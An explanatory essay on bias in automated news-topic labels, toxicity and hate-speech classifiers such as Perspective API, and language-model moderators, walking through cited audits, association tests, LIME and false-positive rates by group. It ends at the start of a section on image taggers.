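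### What the Google News vectors contributed

The classifier used labels from the Times and word vectors from Google News. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) describes these vectors as covering 3 million English words and phrases, with 300 numbers for each.

Researchers usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

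$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths. With only two numbers per word, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. If a classifier learns that "racism" is evidence for a label, words with similar vectors will tend to count as evidence too, even if they were rare in the articles it trained on. This is why classifiers use vectors, and it is also how an association from Google News could affect a label that Times staff chose.

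Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the Google News vectors for gender associations. They looked for pairs of words whose vectors differ in roughly the same direction as those for "man" and "woman", and found "king" and "queen" as well as "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They had thought that professional journalism might show few such associations. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to the female words, so the associations do not come simply from counting neighbouring words. Most of their paper is about removing these associations.

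The standard way to measure an association is the Word Embedding Association Test ("embedding" is another term for a word vector). It adapts a psychological test that times people's responses to words. As *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains, the adapted version uses the similarity between vectors in place of response times. The researcher chooses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as names common among white and Black Americans, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single target word *t* is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

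$$s(t,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(t,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(t,b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the average associations of X and Y, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the associations of all the target words:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{t\in X\cup Y}\,s(t,A,B)}$$

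If the two names in X had associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and the two names in Y had 0.02 and −0.02, the averages would be 0.08 and 0. The standard deviation would be about 0.045, and *d* would be about 1.8, close to its maximum of 2. To check whether chance could produce this result, the researcher would reassign the four names to X and Y in every possible way. Only the original of the six possible assignments gives a difference as large as 0.08, so the probability would be one in six, and the result would be weak evidence. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also warns that a large effect need not be statistically significant. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with the test because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that it systematically overestimates bias.

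*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which introduced the test, reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had already found in people. European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, and male names were closer to career words than female names were. The vectors came from text on the World Wide Web, so the finding about names is a reason to expect similar associations in other word vectors, but it does not measure the ones in Media Cloud.

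*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) is closer to this case because it examines both the Google News vectors and the New York Times corpus. In the Google News vectors, an occupation's closeness to female words followed the share of women who worked in it in 2015, and evenly split occupations showed no measurable lean. Crowd workers also rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation seemed. When the ratings and the employment figures were put into one statistical model, the ratings still predicted the vectors, but the employment figures no longer did.

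Researchers computed separate word vectors for successive three-year stretches of the Times archive. Throughout the period, words for Islam were closer to words such as "terror" and "bomb" than words for Christianity were, and the gap grew after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after the attacks of September 2001. Although the newspaper was reporting real events, a classifier trained on the archive could learn this association and apply it to an unrelated article, such as one about a mosque's building fund.

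Garg and colleagues left Black Americans out of their analysis because they identified ethnic groups by surname, and their method produced almost the same list of surnames for Black and white Americans. So even the study that used both of the classifier's ingredients has no result for the group named in the label.

Media Cloud's *Word Spaces* (2018), which introduced a chart of related words based on the Google News vectors, acknowledged that these vectors reflect "many of the biases in our culture and news reporting". Another Media Cloud tool computed new vectors from the stories being studied, which the team found far more useful, but Media Cloud kept the Google News vectors for its topic labels.

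### How LIME finds the words behind a score

This kind of classifier does not explain its scores. To find out which words were responsible, Bhargava and colleagues used LIME, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. LIME does not need access to the classifier's internal workings. It makes many copies of an article, each with some words removed, and gets the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits those scores with a much simpler model in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit.

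An invented example with two words shows the arithmetic. An article contains "racism" and "virus", and for simplicity all four versions count equally.

| Words left in the article | Classifier's score | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|
| "racism" and "virus" | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| "racism" only | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| "virus" only | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| neither | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The best-fitting simple model starts at 0.12, adds 0.38 if "racism" is present, and subtracts 0.08 if "virus" is present. LIME would therefore show "racism" as the main reason for the high score and "virus" as a small reason against it.

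The example also shows how the method can mislead. In the classifier's own scores, "racism" adds 0.42 when "virus" is absent and 0.34 when it is present, a difference lost in the single figure of 0.38. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge the general criticism that LIME assumes each word adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other words are, which may not be true of a complex model. Much of the meaning of "Black", "Lives" and "Matter", for instance, comes from their combination.

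They ran LIME on 20 randomly chosen articles from each of four sets, with 1,000 altered copies per article. All 80 articles had scored above the tool's threshold of 0.2. They then averaged the weights of the ten most influential words in each article.

The words "racial", "racism", "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women" raised scores. Words for Asian Americans, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people were not among the influential words. Bhargava and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the sampled articles happened not to mention these groups, journalists wrote about them differently, or the groups' concerns were not on the news agenda in those years. The first explanation is hard to rule out with 20 articles per set, because LIME can only give weight to words that appear in an article.

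It also cannot separate the influence of the Times articles from that of Google News. "Hispanic" may raise the score because Times staff applied the label "blacks" to articles that discussed both groups, or because the two words appeared in similar contexts in Google News. Retraining the classifier with different word vectors would help distinguish these explanations. Bhargava and colleagues did not do that, and they mention both sources when they discuss these words.

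### Scores in four sets of articles

The four sets allowed a comparison between articles the classifier had trained on and more recent ones.

| Articles | Number | What the auditors expected |
|---|---|---|
| Times articles that staff had labelled "blacks" | 5,000 | The highest scores |
| Times articles without that label | 5,000 | Topics the label does not cover |
| Black US media, April 2023 | 437 | High scores, second only to the labelled Times articles |
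| National US media, April 2023 | 8,163 | Scores much like those in the training corpus |

Surprisingly, even among stories that passed the threshold, those from Black outlets had lower scores than those from any other set, including the Times articles that staff had not labelled "blacks". Bhargava and colleagues suggest that writers for Black audiences use language unlike that of the Times and Google News.

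The auditors themselves called the expectation behind this result naive. An article in a Black newspaper about a school board or a restaurant may not be about Black people in the sense a librarian would mean, and then a low score is correct. Nobody read all 437 articles to decide which deserved the label, so the low scores do not give an error rate. A newspaper written for Black readers also probably has less need to mention that the people in a story are Black. A classifier that depends on explicit racial words would miss such a story even if it contained no new vocabulary.

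Given the inconsistencies in the archive, some of the unlabelled Times articles with high scores may be ones that staff should have labelled. Bhargava and colleagues treat these high scores as false positives, which is right if the staff's labels are the standard.

Bhargava and colleagues also read the 25 highest-scoring articles in each set. Those from the labelled Times articles and from the national media of 2023 were largely about police, juries and lawsuits, and many dealt with racism and discrimination. The top articles from Black outlets were more varied, with fewer police stories, more stories about individuals and more accounts of systemic harm. The researchers connect this with older findings that American news coverage of Black people concentrated on crime, victimhood and poverty.

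The comparison is uneven because the sets differ so much in size. The top 25 articles make up 0.3% of the 8,163 national articles but nearly 6% of the 437 from Black outlets, so the Black outlets' top 25 reaches much further down the ranking. For that reason alone, one would expect it to be more varied and have lower scores. This problem does not affect the finding of lower scores among all the Black outlets' stories above the threshold. Only one person read each article, and both modern sets come from one month, in which one or two big court cases could fill a good part of a top 25.

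### The pandemic and Black Lives Matter

After reading the top-scoring articles, Bhargava and colleagues chose eight more by hand, in areas where they already suspected the classifier would fail, and they describe the results for six. This is a reasonable way to look for kinds of failure, but articles selected this way cannot show how common those failures are.

Two of the six were the pandemic articles from Fox News (0.35) and CNN (0.04). Bhargava and colleagues conclude from the Fox score that the word "racism" counts toward the label whichever group is the target, and from the low CNN score that the label does not work as a general detector of stories about racism. What they call a "racism detector" therefore detects only some racism, and only when the article uses the expected words.

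The CNN article also shows that an old classifier can correctly label some new subjects. The classifier labelled the article as health coverage even though nothing in the Times archive concerned COVID-19. Familiar words about hospitals and infections may be enough for it to recognise an article about a new disease as health coverage.

The other four articles were about Black Lives Matter, two from each outlet. Three of them got the label, with scores from 0.65 to 0.77, and the word that raised their scores most was "Black". The fourth, a Fox News article about the movement's fundraising, scored 0.02. It mostly used the initials "BLM" instead of the full name.

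American newspapers had long used "BLM" for the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency that manages much of the public land in the West. If the Google News vectors include the initials, the vector for "BLM" may well be close to those for words about grazing and mining. Bhargava and colleagues did not check this, and they attribute the low score to a change in usage after the archive ended. Under either explanation, the article no longer contained the one word that had put the other three over the threshold.

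Lowering the threshold enough to catch an article that scores 0.02 would not have solved the problem, because the tool would then also display the label on stories like CNN's pandemic article, which scored twice as high.

The classifier missed the one story that mainly used the initials "BLM". Savage (2025) overstates this in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, Media Cloud's announcement of the audit, by reporting that the classifier entirely missed "those referring only to 'BLM'", which implies that there were several such stories and that they used only the initials.

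### Prejudice, old words or keyword matching

The classifier's old vocabulary is a good explanation for the 0.02. The result could have occurred without any prejudice against Black Lives Matter at the Times or elsewhere, and a new abbreviation for a bank or a trade agreement could have caused the same problem. A fair test would try several recent abbreviations, some connected with race and some not, and compare how often the classifier misses each kind.

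This kind of omission can do harm even when its cause is innocent. A researcher who used this label to count coverage of Black Americans would miss articles that refer to a major Black political movement by its initials. This counts as erasing if there is evidence that the omission continues an older pattern of neglect. Such omissions may also affect some groups more than others, because people who object to the names society gives them have a reason to coin new ones. Bhargava and colleagues expect similar misses for #SayHerName, a campaign about Black women killed by police, but they did not test this.

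The classifier labelled the three Black Lives Matter articles correctly, but apparently by matching the keyword "Black" in the movement's name. Testing it on articles about Black Friday sales could show how shallow this matching is. It may do well on them, since words about shopping would count against the label, but the audit does not show whether it would.

The link between "racism" and the label comes closest to inherited prejudice. There is no sign that the librarians who labelled the articles meant any harm, and they may have labelled every article correctly. If most of the racism that the Times covered between 1987 and 2007 was against Black people, a classifier trained on accurate labels would still learn to associate racism with Black people. The prejudice, if that is the right word, would then lie in what the newspaper chose to cover and in the builders' decision to keep only the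 600 most frequent labels, which left the classifier with no Asian-related alternative for the Fox article.

The evidence for this link is fairly good by the standards of the audit. "Racism" and "racial" were influential words in the LIME samples as well as in the Fox article. The comparison with CNN adds less, because the two articles differed in many ways besides that one word. A cleaner experiment would change only the group described in an article about racism. If replacing "Black" with "Asian" hardly changed the score for "blacks", that would show that the label doesn't depend much on who the victims were.

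"Hispanic", "minorities" and "women" are harder to interpret. Articles about hiring or university admissions often list several groups together, and a librarian could correctly give such an article the label "blacks" along with others. A classifier trained on these articles would learn that the word "Hispanic" makes the label more likely, which is true in that archive. This association causes harm when the classifier applies the label to an article about Hispanic people alone. The audit makes this error plausible but does not report an example.

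The police and court stories are the best evidence of a stereotype. Suppose a researcher used the label to gather coverage of Black Americans and read the highest-scoring stories first. In the national set, these would be mostly about policing and lawsuits, and stories from the Black press would tend to rank lower. The researcher might well report that the news presents Black people mainly in connection with crime, and be right about the national media, but the tool would also have ranked much of the differing coverage lower. A more benign reading is also possible, because many of these stories were about discrimination and violence against Black people, and a high score for such serious subjects is not an insult. To decide between the two readings, someone would have to label a random sample by hand and estimate how many ordinary stories about Black people the classifier had missed.

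The newspaper's staff chose the label's wording, and the classifier only repeated it. Displaying "Black Americans" instead would have spared users a dated term, but it would not have changed any scores, so the Fox article about anti-Asian discrimination would still have had the wrong label.

Bhargava and colleagues write that none of them identifies as Black American and that such experience would have made the work stronger. To partly make up for this, they asked Black researchers and newspaper editors for comments. The limitation matters most where the study relied on the team's own reading and judgment, such as in deciding what a layperson would expect the label to cover.

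### What carries over to language models

Bhargava and colleagues extend their warning to any large language model used to find stories, write summaries or choose an audience, but they did not test one. Their classifier combined word vectors from 2013 with a list of labels from 2007, and newer systems differ from it in ways that affect these failures.

The vectors gave each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the sentence. A language model computes a new list for each occurrence from the words around it, so "BLM" in a story about a protest gets different numbers from "BLM" in a story about grazing rights. News from the past decade also contains the movement's initials many times, so a model trained on it is unlikely to repeat this particular miss. Associations with groups can still persist in language models, and researchers have had to adapt their tests to detect them. *Measuring Bias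 in Contextualized Word Representations*, for example, placed the words from the association test in template sentences so that a model could process them in context.

Language models also go out of date. Bhargava and colleagues cite studies by Jonas Wallat and colleagues in 2024 and Chenghao Zhu and colleagues in 2025 as evidence of "temporal bias" in such models, and note that researchers have tried various ways of supplying current context. The two studies support the expectation that a model will do worse on events and terms from after its training, but they do not establish that the mistakes fall more heavily on minorities. A current model could have the same trouble with the name of a movement coined last month that the Times classifier had with "BLM", unless its instructions explain the name.

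A newsroom can change its list of labels without retraining a model. The Times has changed its own list since 2007. IPTC's *Tagging tool at The New York Times* describes a team that reviews the labels on articles, corrects the rules when the software suggests a wrong subject or misses a right one, and sends the newsroom a daily report of new terms. Media Cloud had a copy of the old list but no team to do this work.

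Bermejo and colleagues at Media Cloud recently used a language model to sort 167 academic papers that had used the archive. The model suggested three topics for each paper, and the staff reviewed every suggestion, kept the best two and merged near-duplicates such as "Journalism Studies" and "Communication Studies". This left 28 topics, including "Asian Studies", which applied to only one paper. A cut by frequency, like the one that produced the classifier's 600 labels, would have removed it. Media Cloud now adds almost 400,000 stories a day, which is too many for people to review by hand as they did with the 167 papers.

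## Toxicity and hate-speech labels on comments and posts

Software that labels readers' comments usually scores each one for how likely it is to be abusive, rather than assigning it a topic, and the site decides what to do with the comment. The best-known service is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. In 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*), and the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb had built it into their comment systems.

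Researchers have found two kinds of unfair scoring in Perspective and its competitors. A harmless comment may score high for toxicity because it names a group that abusers often attack, or because its author writes African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans use. More careful annotators could prevent some of the unfair scores caused by dialect, but would do little about those caused by group names.

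### How annotators' answers become a score

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. The crowd workers who labelled Perspective's training comments saw only the text, not who wrote it. Their instructions were looser than the public definition, because they could label a comment toxic if it was either rude or seemed likely to drive people away. A rude joke that everyone in the thread enjoyed would therefore qualify.

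People disagree about what counts as rude, and developers often reduce their judgments to a single label before training a classifier. In one widely used collection of 24,783 tweets, at least three crowd workers labelled each tweet, and later researchers used the majority's answer as the label. Those labels don't record whether one worker in three thought a tweet was fine, so a classifier trained on them can't learn from that disagreement.

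Perspective scores comments from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of readers would object, or that the comment is worse than one that scores 0.7. Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a collection in which half the texts were toxic, and the share in real discussions is rarely that high. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues estimated in 2018 that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets were abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. Where abuse is that rare, a high score will be wrong more often than readers would expect from the number.

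The service also scores each text separately, using only the first 501 characters. It has no information about who is speaking to whom, so a comment that quotes an insult to condemn it can receive a score similar to that of the insult.

### What sites do with the score

In June 2017 the New York Times announced that Perspective would let it open comments on most of its articles by the end of the year, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. The newspaper wanted to let more readers speak, and that benefit has to be weighed against the harm done when software wrongly holds comments back.

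Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, describe the usual arrangements. A site can show the score to a human moderator, who makes the decision. It can let software handle the clear cases and send a person only the comments that score near the threshold. A small site with no moderators may simply delete everything above the threshold, although Jigsaw advises against full automation. Deletion is also not the only option, since a site can hold a comment for a while, put a warning on it, or leave it up and stop recommending it, so that few people see it. (Advertisers use a hate-speech category of their own to rate whole pages.)

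### Counting false positives by group

A classifier can be accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes on one group's comments. The usual way to check is to calculate the false positive rate separately for each group *g*:

$$\text{FPR}_g=\frac{\text{acceptable comments from } g \text{ that the classifier flagged}}{\text{all acceptable comments from } g}$$

Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 comments. The table gives one invented result for group A and two possible results for group B.

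| | Acceptable | Abusive | Acceptable, flagged | Abusive, flagged | All flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 170 | 10% |
| Group B, if the classifier is harsher on it | 900 | 100 | 180 | 80 | 260 | 20% |
| Group B, if it writes more abuse | 800 | 200 | 80 | 160 | 240 | 10% |

Either way, the classifier flags about 50% more comments from group B than from group A. No one could tell from the flag counts alone whether the software was unfair or group B was ruder. To find out, someone has to read the comments and decide which are acceptable.

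Annotators can also mislabel comments, and their errors can hide a classifier's unfairness. Suppose the classifier is harsher on group B and wrongly flags 180 of its acceptable comments, but the annotators make the same mistake on 100 of them and label those abusive. Group B is now recorded as having 800 acceptable comments, of which the classifier flagged 80. Its recorded false positive rate is therefore 10%, the same as group A's.

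### When naming a group raises the score

Jigsaw's own researchers discovered that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements containing group names, such as "I am a gay man" (Dixon, Li and colleagues, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, 2018). Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where people often used "gay" as an insult. The annotators may have labelled all these comments correctly, but because the word appeared disproportionately often in toxic ones, the classifier treated it as evidence of toxicity, much as the New York Times classifier treated "racism" as evidence for the label "blacks".

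Dixon and colleagues showed this with template sentences in which only the group name changed. The following year, in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) gave the example of toxicity classifiers that marked "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". Jigsaw ran a public competition on the problem, and Borkan and colleagues (2019) released a test set of real comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity.

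The association between words for minorities and hate-speech labels can be very strong in collections of abusive posts. In HateXplain, one such collection, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found that annotators had labelled as hate speech 85% of the sentences containing a word from a list of neutral terms for minorities. A classifier that labelled every such sentence hateful would be right 85% of the time on those sentences, but it would be useless for a news site's comments on a Pride march.

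The same researchers checked in 2024 whether five commercial services still had the problem. They replaced a word for a minority with a word for the corresponding majority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. This gave 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score on all five services, in both sets. For "gay" the average difference was 0.24, enough to move a comment from 0.5 to just above a threshold of 0.7. Words for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than "white". So naming a minority raises the score for groups whose names often appear in abuse, but not for minorities in general, as Dixon and colleagues' explanation predicts.

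Labelling "I am a gay man" as toxic is demeaning, one of the four types of representational harm, because it treats being gay as an insult. If the site then hides the comment, the harm is also erasing, because it removes gay people and the subject of their lives from the discussion while insults without a telltale word stay up.

### African American English marked as offensive

A comment in African American English can score high for toxicity even if it doesn't mention Black people. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for the cause in two collections of labelled tweets, one of 24,783 and the other of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using a program trained on tweets from neighbourhoods of different racial make-up. The more a tweet's words matched African American English, the more likely annotators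 were to have labelled it offensive or abusive. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 for "abusive" in the larger.

They then trained a research classifier on each collection. The first classifier wrongly labelled as offensive 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that annotators had not put in that category, compared with 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English. On the larger collection, the corresponding rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The first classifier also labelled 7.9% of the objectionable white-aligned tweets as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

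The 46.3% may be too high or too low. The collection had a separate category for hate speech, so some of these errors may be hateful tweets that the classifier put in the milder category. But if annotators called harmless tweets offensive because of the dialect, the classifier's errors on those tweets count as correct labels, and the true rate is higher.

To test whether annotators do make this mistake, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. They split crowd workers into three sets and collected five judgements per tweet from each. One set saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat this as a clue to the author's race. The third considered the author's likely race directly. The results for tweets in African American English were as follows.

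| What the workers knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drop in the middle column is large for such a small change in the instructions, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the last column, only the difference for race was statistically significant. The experiment shows that context changes the labels, but it can't show which labels are right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The drop could therefore include real insults that workers let pass to look fair, as well as mistakes corrected by workers who recognised a friendly greeting in a dialect they knew.

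Later work by Maarten Sap's group supports the simple explanation that many annotators misjudge the dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 study by the group in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to object to anti-Black language.

The problem extended beyond two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by people who mostly used words associated with Black neighbourhoods ("black-aligned") and tweets by people who mostly used words associated with white neighbourhoods.

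| Collection and label | Black-aligned tweets labelled | White-aligned tweets labelled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, "sexism" | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, "sexism" | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others, "offensive" | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others, "harassment" | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and others, "abusive" | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Feminist and anti-racist activists annotated the second collection, and its ratio is no better than the others, so choosing well-meaning annotators is evidently not enough. How researchers gather the tweets also matters. Several of these teams searched Twitter for words on a list of hateful terms, and some words on such lists are in everyday use in African American English. The dialect was therefore over-represented among the examples of abuse before anyone labelled a tweet.

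Labelling ordinary Black speech as offensive is mainly stereotyping, because it applies an old, over-general belief that Black people are coarse or aggressive to people who are only greeting a friend. It also demeans the dialect. If a site removes a comment because of the label, it adds an allocational harm, since the author loses the use of a service that others keep.

### The objection that the groups write different things

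Davidson and colleagues measured how many tweets each classifier flagged, but nobody had read those tweets to decide which were acceptable. Their ratios could come from an unfair classifier or from a real difference in how often each group writes something abusive, as with group B in the invented example. Sap and colleagues' comparisons across large collections have the same weakness, and they state that they assumed the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect. Their false positive rates are better evidence because they cover only tweets that the annotators had not called offensive.

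To meet the objection, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same keyword. One keyword was the variant of the n-word that ends in "-a", which Black Americans commonly use among themselves without hostility. It was fifteen times as frequent in the black-aligned tweets, so it could explain much of the gap. Among tweets that contained it, the differences mostly shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on Davidson and others' collection labelled 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets as hate speech, against 64.5% of the white-aligned ones, though it still labelled more of the black-aligned tweets as offensive (41.8% against 34.7%). Among tweets that contained a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on Founta and others' collection labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, a wider gap than in the comparison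 without keywords.

The shrinking gaps support the objection less than they seem to. If a classifier treats a word as hateful whenever it appears, it is unfair to a group that uses the word harmlessly every day. Comparing only tweets that contain the word removes this effect from the comparison. The classifier also labelled more than half of the black-aligned tweets containing the first keyword as hate speech, although most such uses are probably friendly.

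A better comparison uses sentences with the same meaning but different wording. Sap and colleagues had Perspective score sentences for toxicity that a linguist had paired as equivalent. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, scored 95%. A greeting with "bro" scored 7%, and the same greeting with the n-word variant scored 90%. Two pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but differences in meaning can't explain these scores.

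HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021, uses the same word for different purposes. For example, "queer" appears in an insult and also in "We fought hard for queer rights." Sabadin and colleagues report that the four systems in the original test, two of them commercial, correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but almost all of the harmless swearing. Their training data probably included plenty of friendly swearing and very few friendly uses of slurs.

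The two groups may well differ in how often they write abuse, and nobody has measured this properly, so the raw ratio of about two is a poor estimate of how unfair the classifiers were. The paired sentences still show that wording alone can determine the score.

### Five commercial services

Most of this research used classifiers that no site had adopted. *Lost in Moderation* is more useful for judging public products. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. They used several collections of labelled text, each half hateful and half not. Results differed greatly between Civil Comments, which contains fairly long comments by real people, and ToxiGen, which consists of partly machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs.

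| Service | Civil Comments: false positives | Civil Comments: false negatives | ToxiGen: false positives | ToxiGen: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

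(OpenAI's last figure does not fit the accuracy of 70.3% reported for the same test, which implies that it missed about 54%.)

Perspective wrongly flagged very little text in Civil Comments or ToxiGen at the threshold used here, but it missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published Civil Comments, and this may have helped Perspective on that dataset. On short posts from HateXplain, Perspective's false positive rate was 42.3%, and no service had a rate below 41%. A publisher could reasonably conclude that error rates depend as much on the kind of comment as on the supplier.

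Google's service had the worst result for a single group. Given 200 hateful and 200 acceptable sentences about Jewish people, it flagged 385, including at least 185 of the acceptable ones. An archive or forum that deleted whatever the service flagged would lose almost everything written about Jews, including their own accounts of antisemitism.

Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives to find their causes. Of Microsoft's, 27% were neutral sentences in which a group's name alone had produced the score. The share for Perspective was 6%, which may reflect Jigsaw's earlier work on the problem. Harmless uses of slurs were a bigger cause there, at 23%. Dialect accounted for between 1% and 7%, depending on the service, but that share also depends on how much African American English the collections contained, so a low figure does not show that the dialect problem had gone away. The two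 researchers sometimes disagreed with the collections' own labels, and judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful.

False negatives are also more common for some groups than others. The services often missed hatred of disabled people, and Microsoft's in particular missed hatred of Asian and Latino people. A lower threshold would catch more of this hatred but also produce more false positives.

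### Language models as moderators

Many sites now use a general language model, or a moderation service built on one, to judge comments. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, which combined the same phrases with the names of 125 different groups. The systems included Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced several of these.

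On friendly sentences without slurs, most of the systems gave average hate scores below 0.02, while Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Some of those higher scores are not errors, because they come from sentences praising groups such as white nationalists, which a moderator may well want flagged. The low scores suggest that the newer systems were much less prone to treat a group's name as abuse in simple sentences. Real comments are more complex, however, and an average score does not show how often a system wrongly flags harmless text.

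The systems scored slurs very differently. For sentences that called people "great" but used a slur for Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and those of OpenAI's moderation service from 0.018 to 0.142. Neither set of scores is obviously wrong, because the systems had only the sentence, which may well be an insult if a stranger wrote it but may be affectionate if a member of the group did. A publisher that switched suppliers would also change how it treats reclaimed slurs, perhaps without noticing.

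Group names and dialect can still change a language model's judgement when they indicate who is speaking. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added signs of a speaker's ethnicity to statements and counted how often the model's label flipped. The 2024 version of the paper describes two ways of doing this, either putting a phrase such as "The [ethnicity] person said" before the statement or having another language model rewrite it in a dialect. Labels flipped more often for some ethnicities than for others, and less often in larger models. The dialect test keeps the meaning nearly fixed, but a model's imitation of a dialect can be a caricature, and some flips could be reactions to the caricature.

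The most recent evidence, from October 2026, concerns languages more than dialects. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the safety-software company Tuteliq, tested five freely available systems in eleven languages. Two were current "guard models", which are language models built to spot harmful text. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones with similar wording. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters. These results make it unlikely that better models have solved the problem of judging text by its vocabulary, though the study did not test how today's models treat African American English.

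### The end of Perspective

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will shut down on the 31st. Jigsaw explained in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI had advanced and that there was less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped taking new access requests after February 2026 and is not helping customers move to another service. The list of publishers using Perspective, which includes the New York Times and Vox Media, is several years old. Some may already have switched, and the rest will need a replacement by January.

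Language models will probably replace Google's Perspective API for labelling abusive comments. In the forum thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a representative of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, wrote that its customers were using a language-model feature that they could adapt to their own community's rules. A forum for Black or gay users, for example, could explain its norms in the instructions. But each site would then write its own definition of abuse, and hundreds of sets of private instructions will be harder for outsiders to test than one public service.

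Perspective's judgements will continue to affect other systems after it is gone. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and its makers warn of bias against vulnerable minorities. Google and DeepMind have also reported using Perspective to remove text flagged as toxic from their language models' training data. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues argue that this removed a disproportionate amount of African American English and of writing by and about LGBTQIA+ people. A model trained on the remaining text would have fewer examples of how these groups ordinarily write, so it would be less likely to recognise their harmless comments as harmless when a site uses it for moderation.

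## Labels on people in photographs and video

A researcher can check which words in a comment raised its score. Software receives a photograph as a grid of coloured pixels, so any word it attaches to the photograph has to come from what it learned in training.

### From coloured dots to words

An image tagger is a classifier for pictures. A neural network converts the pixels into a list of numbers that summarises shapes, colours and textures. A final step uses those numbers to score every label in a fixed vocabulary, much as a news topic classifier scores topics.

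A high confidence score means that a label probably fits the image, not that it is important. Google claimed that its tagging service, Cloud Vision, reported a label's relevance separately from its confidence, but Wang and colleagues noticed that it gave the same number for both. The tags on a press photograph are therefore the ones the software rates most likely to fit, and a caption writer might not have chosen any of them.

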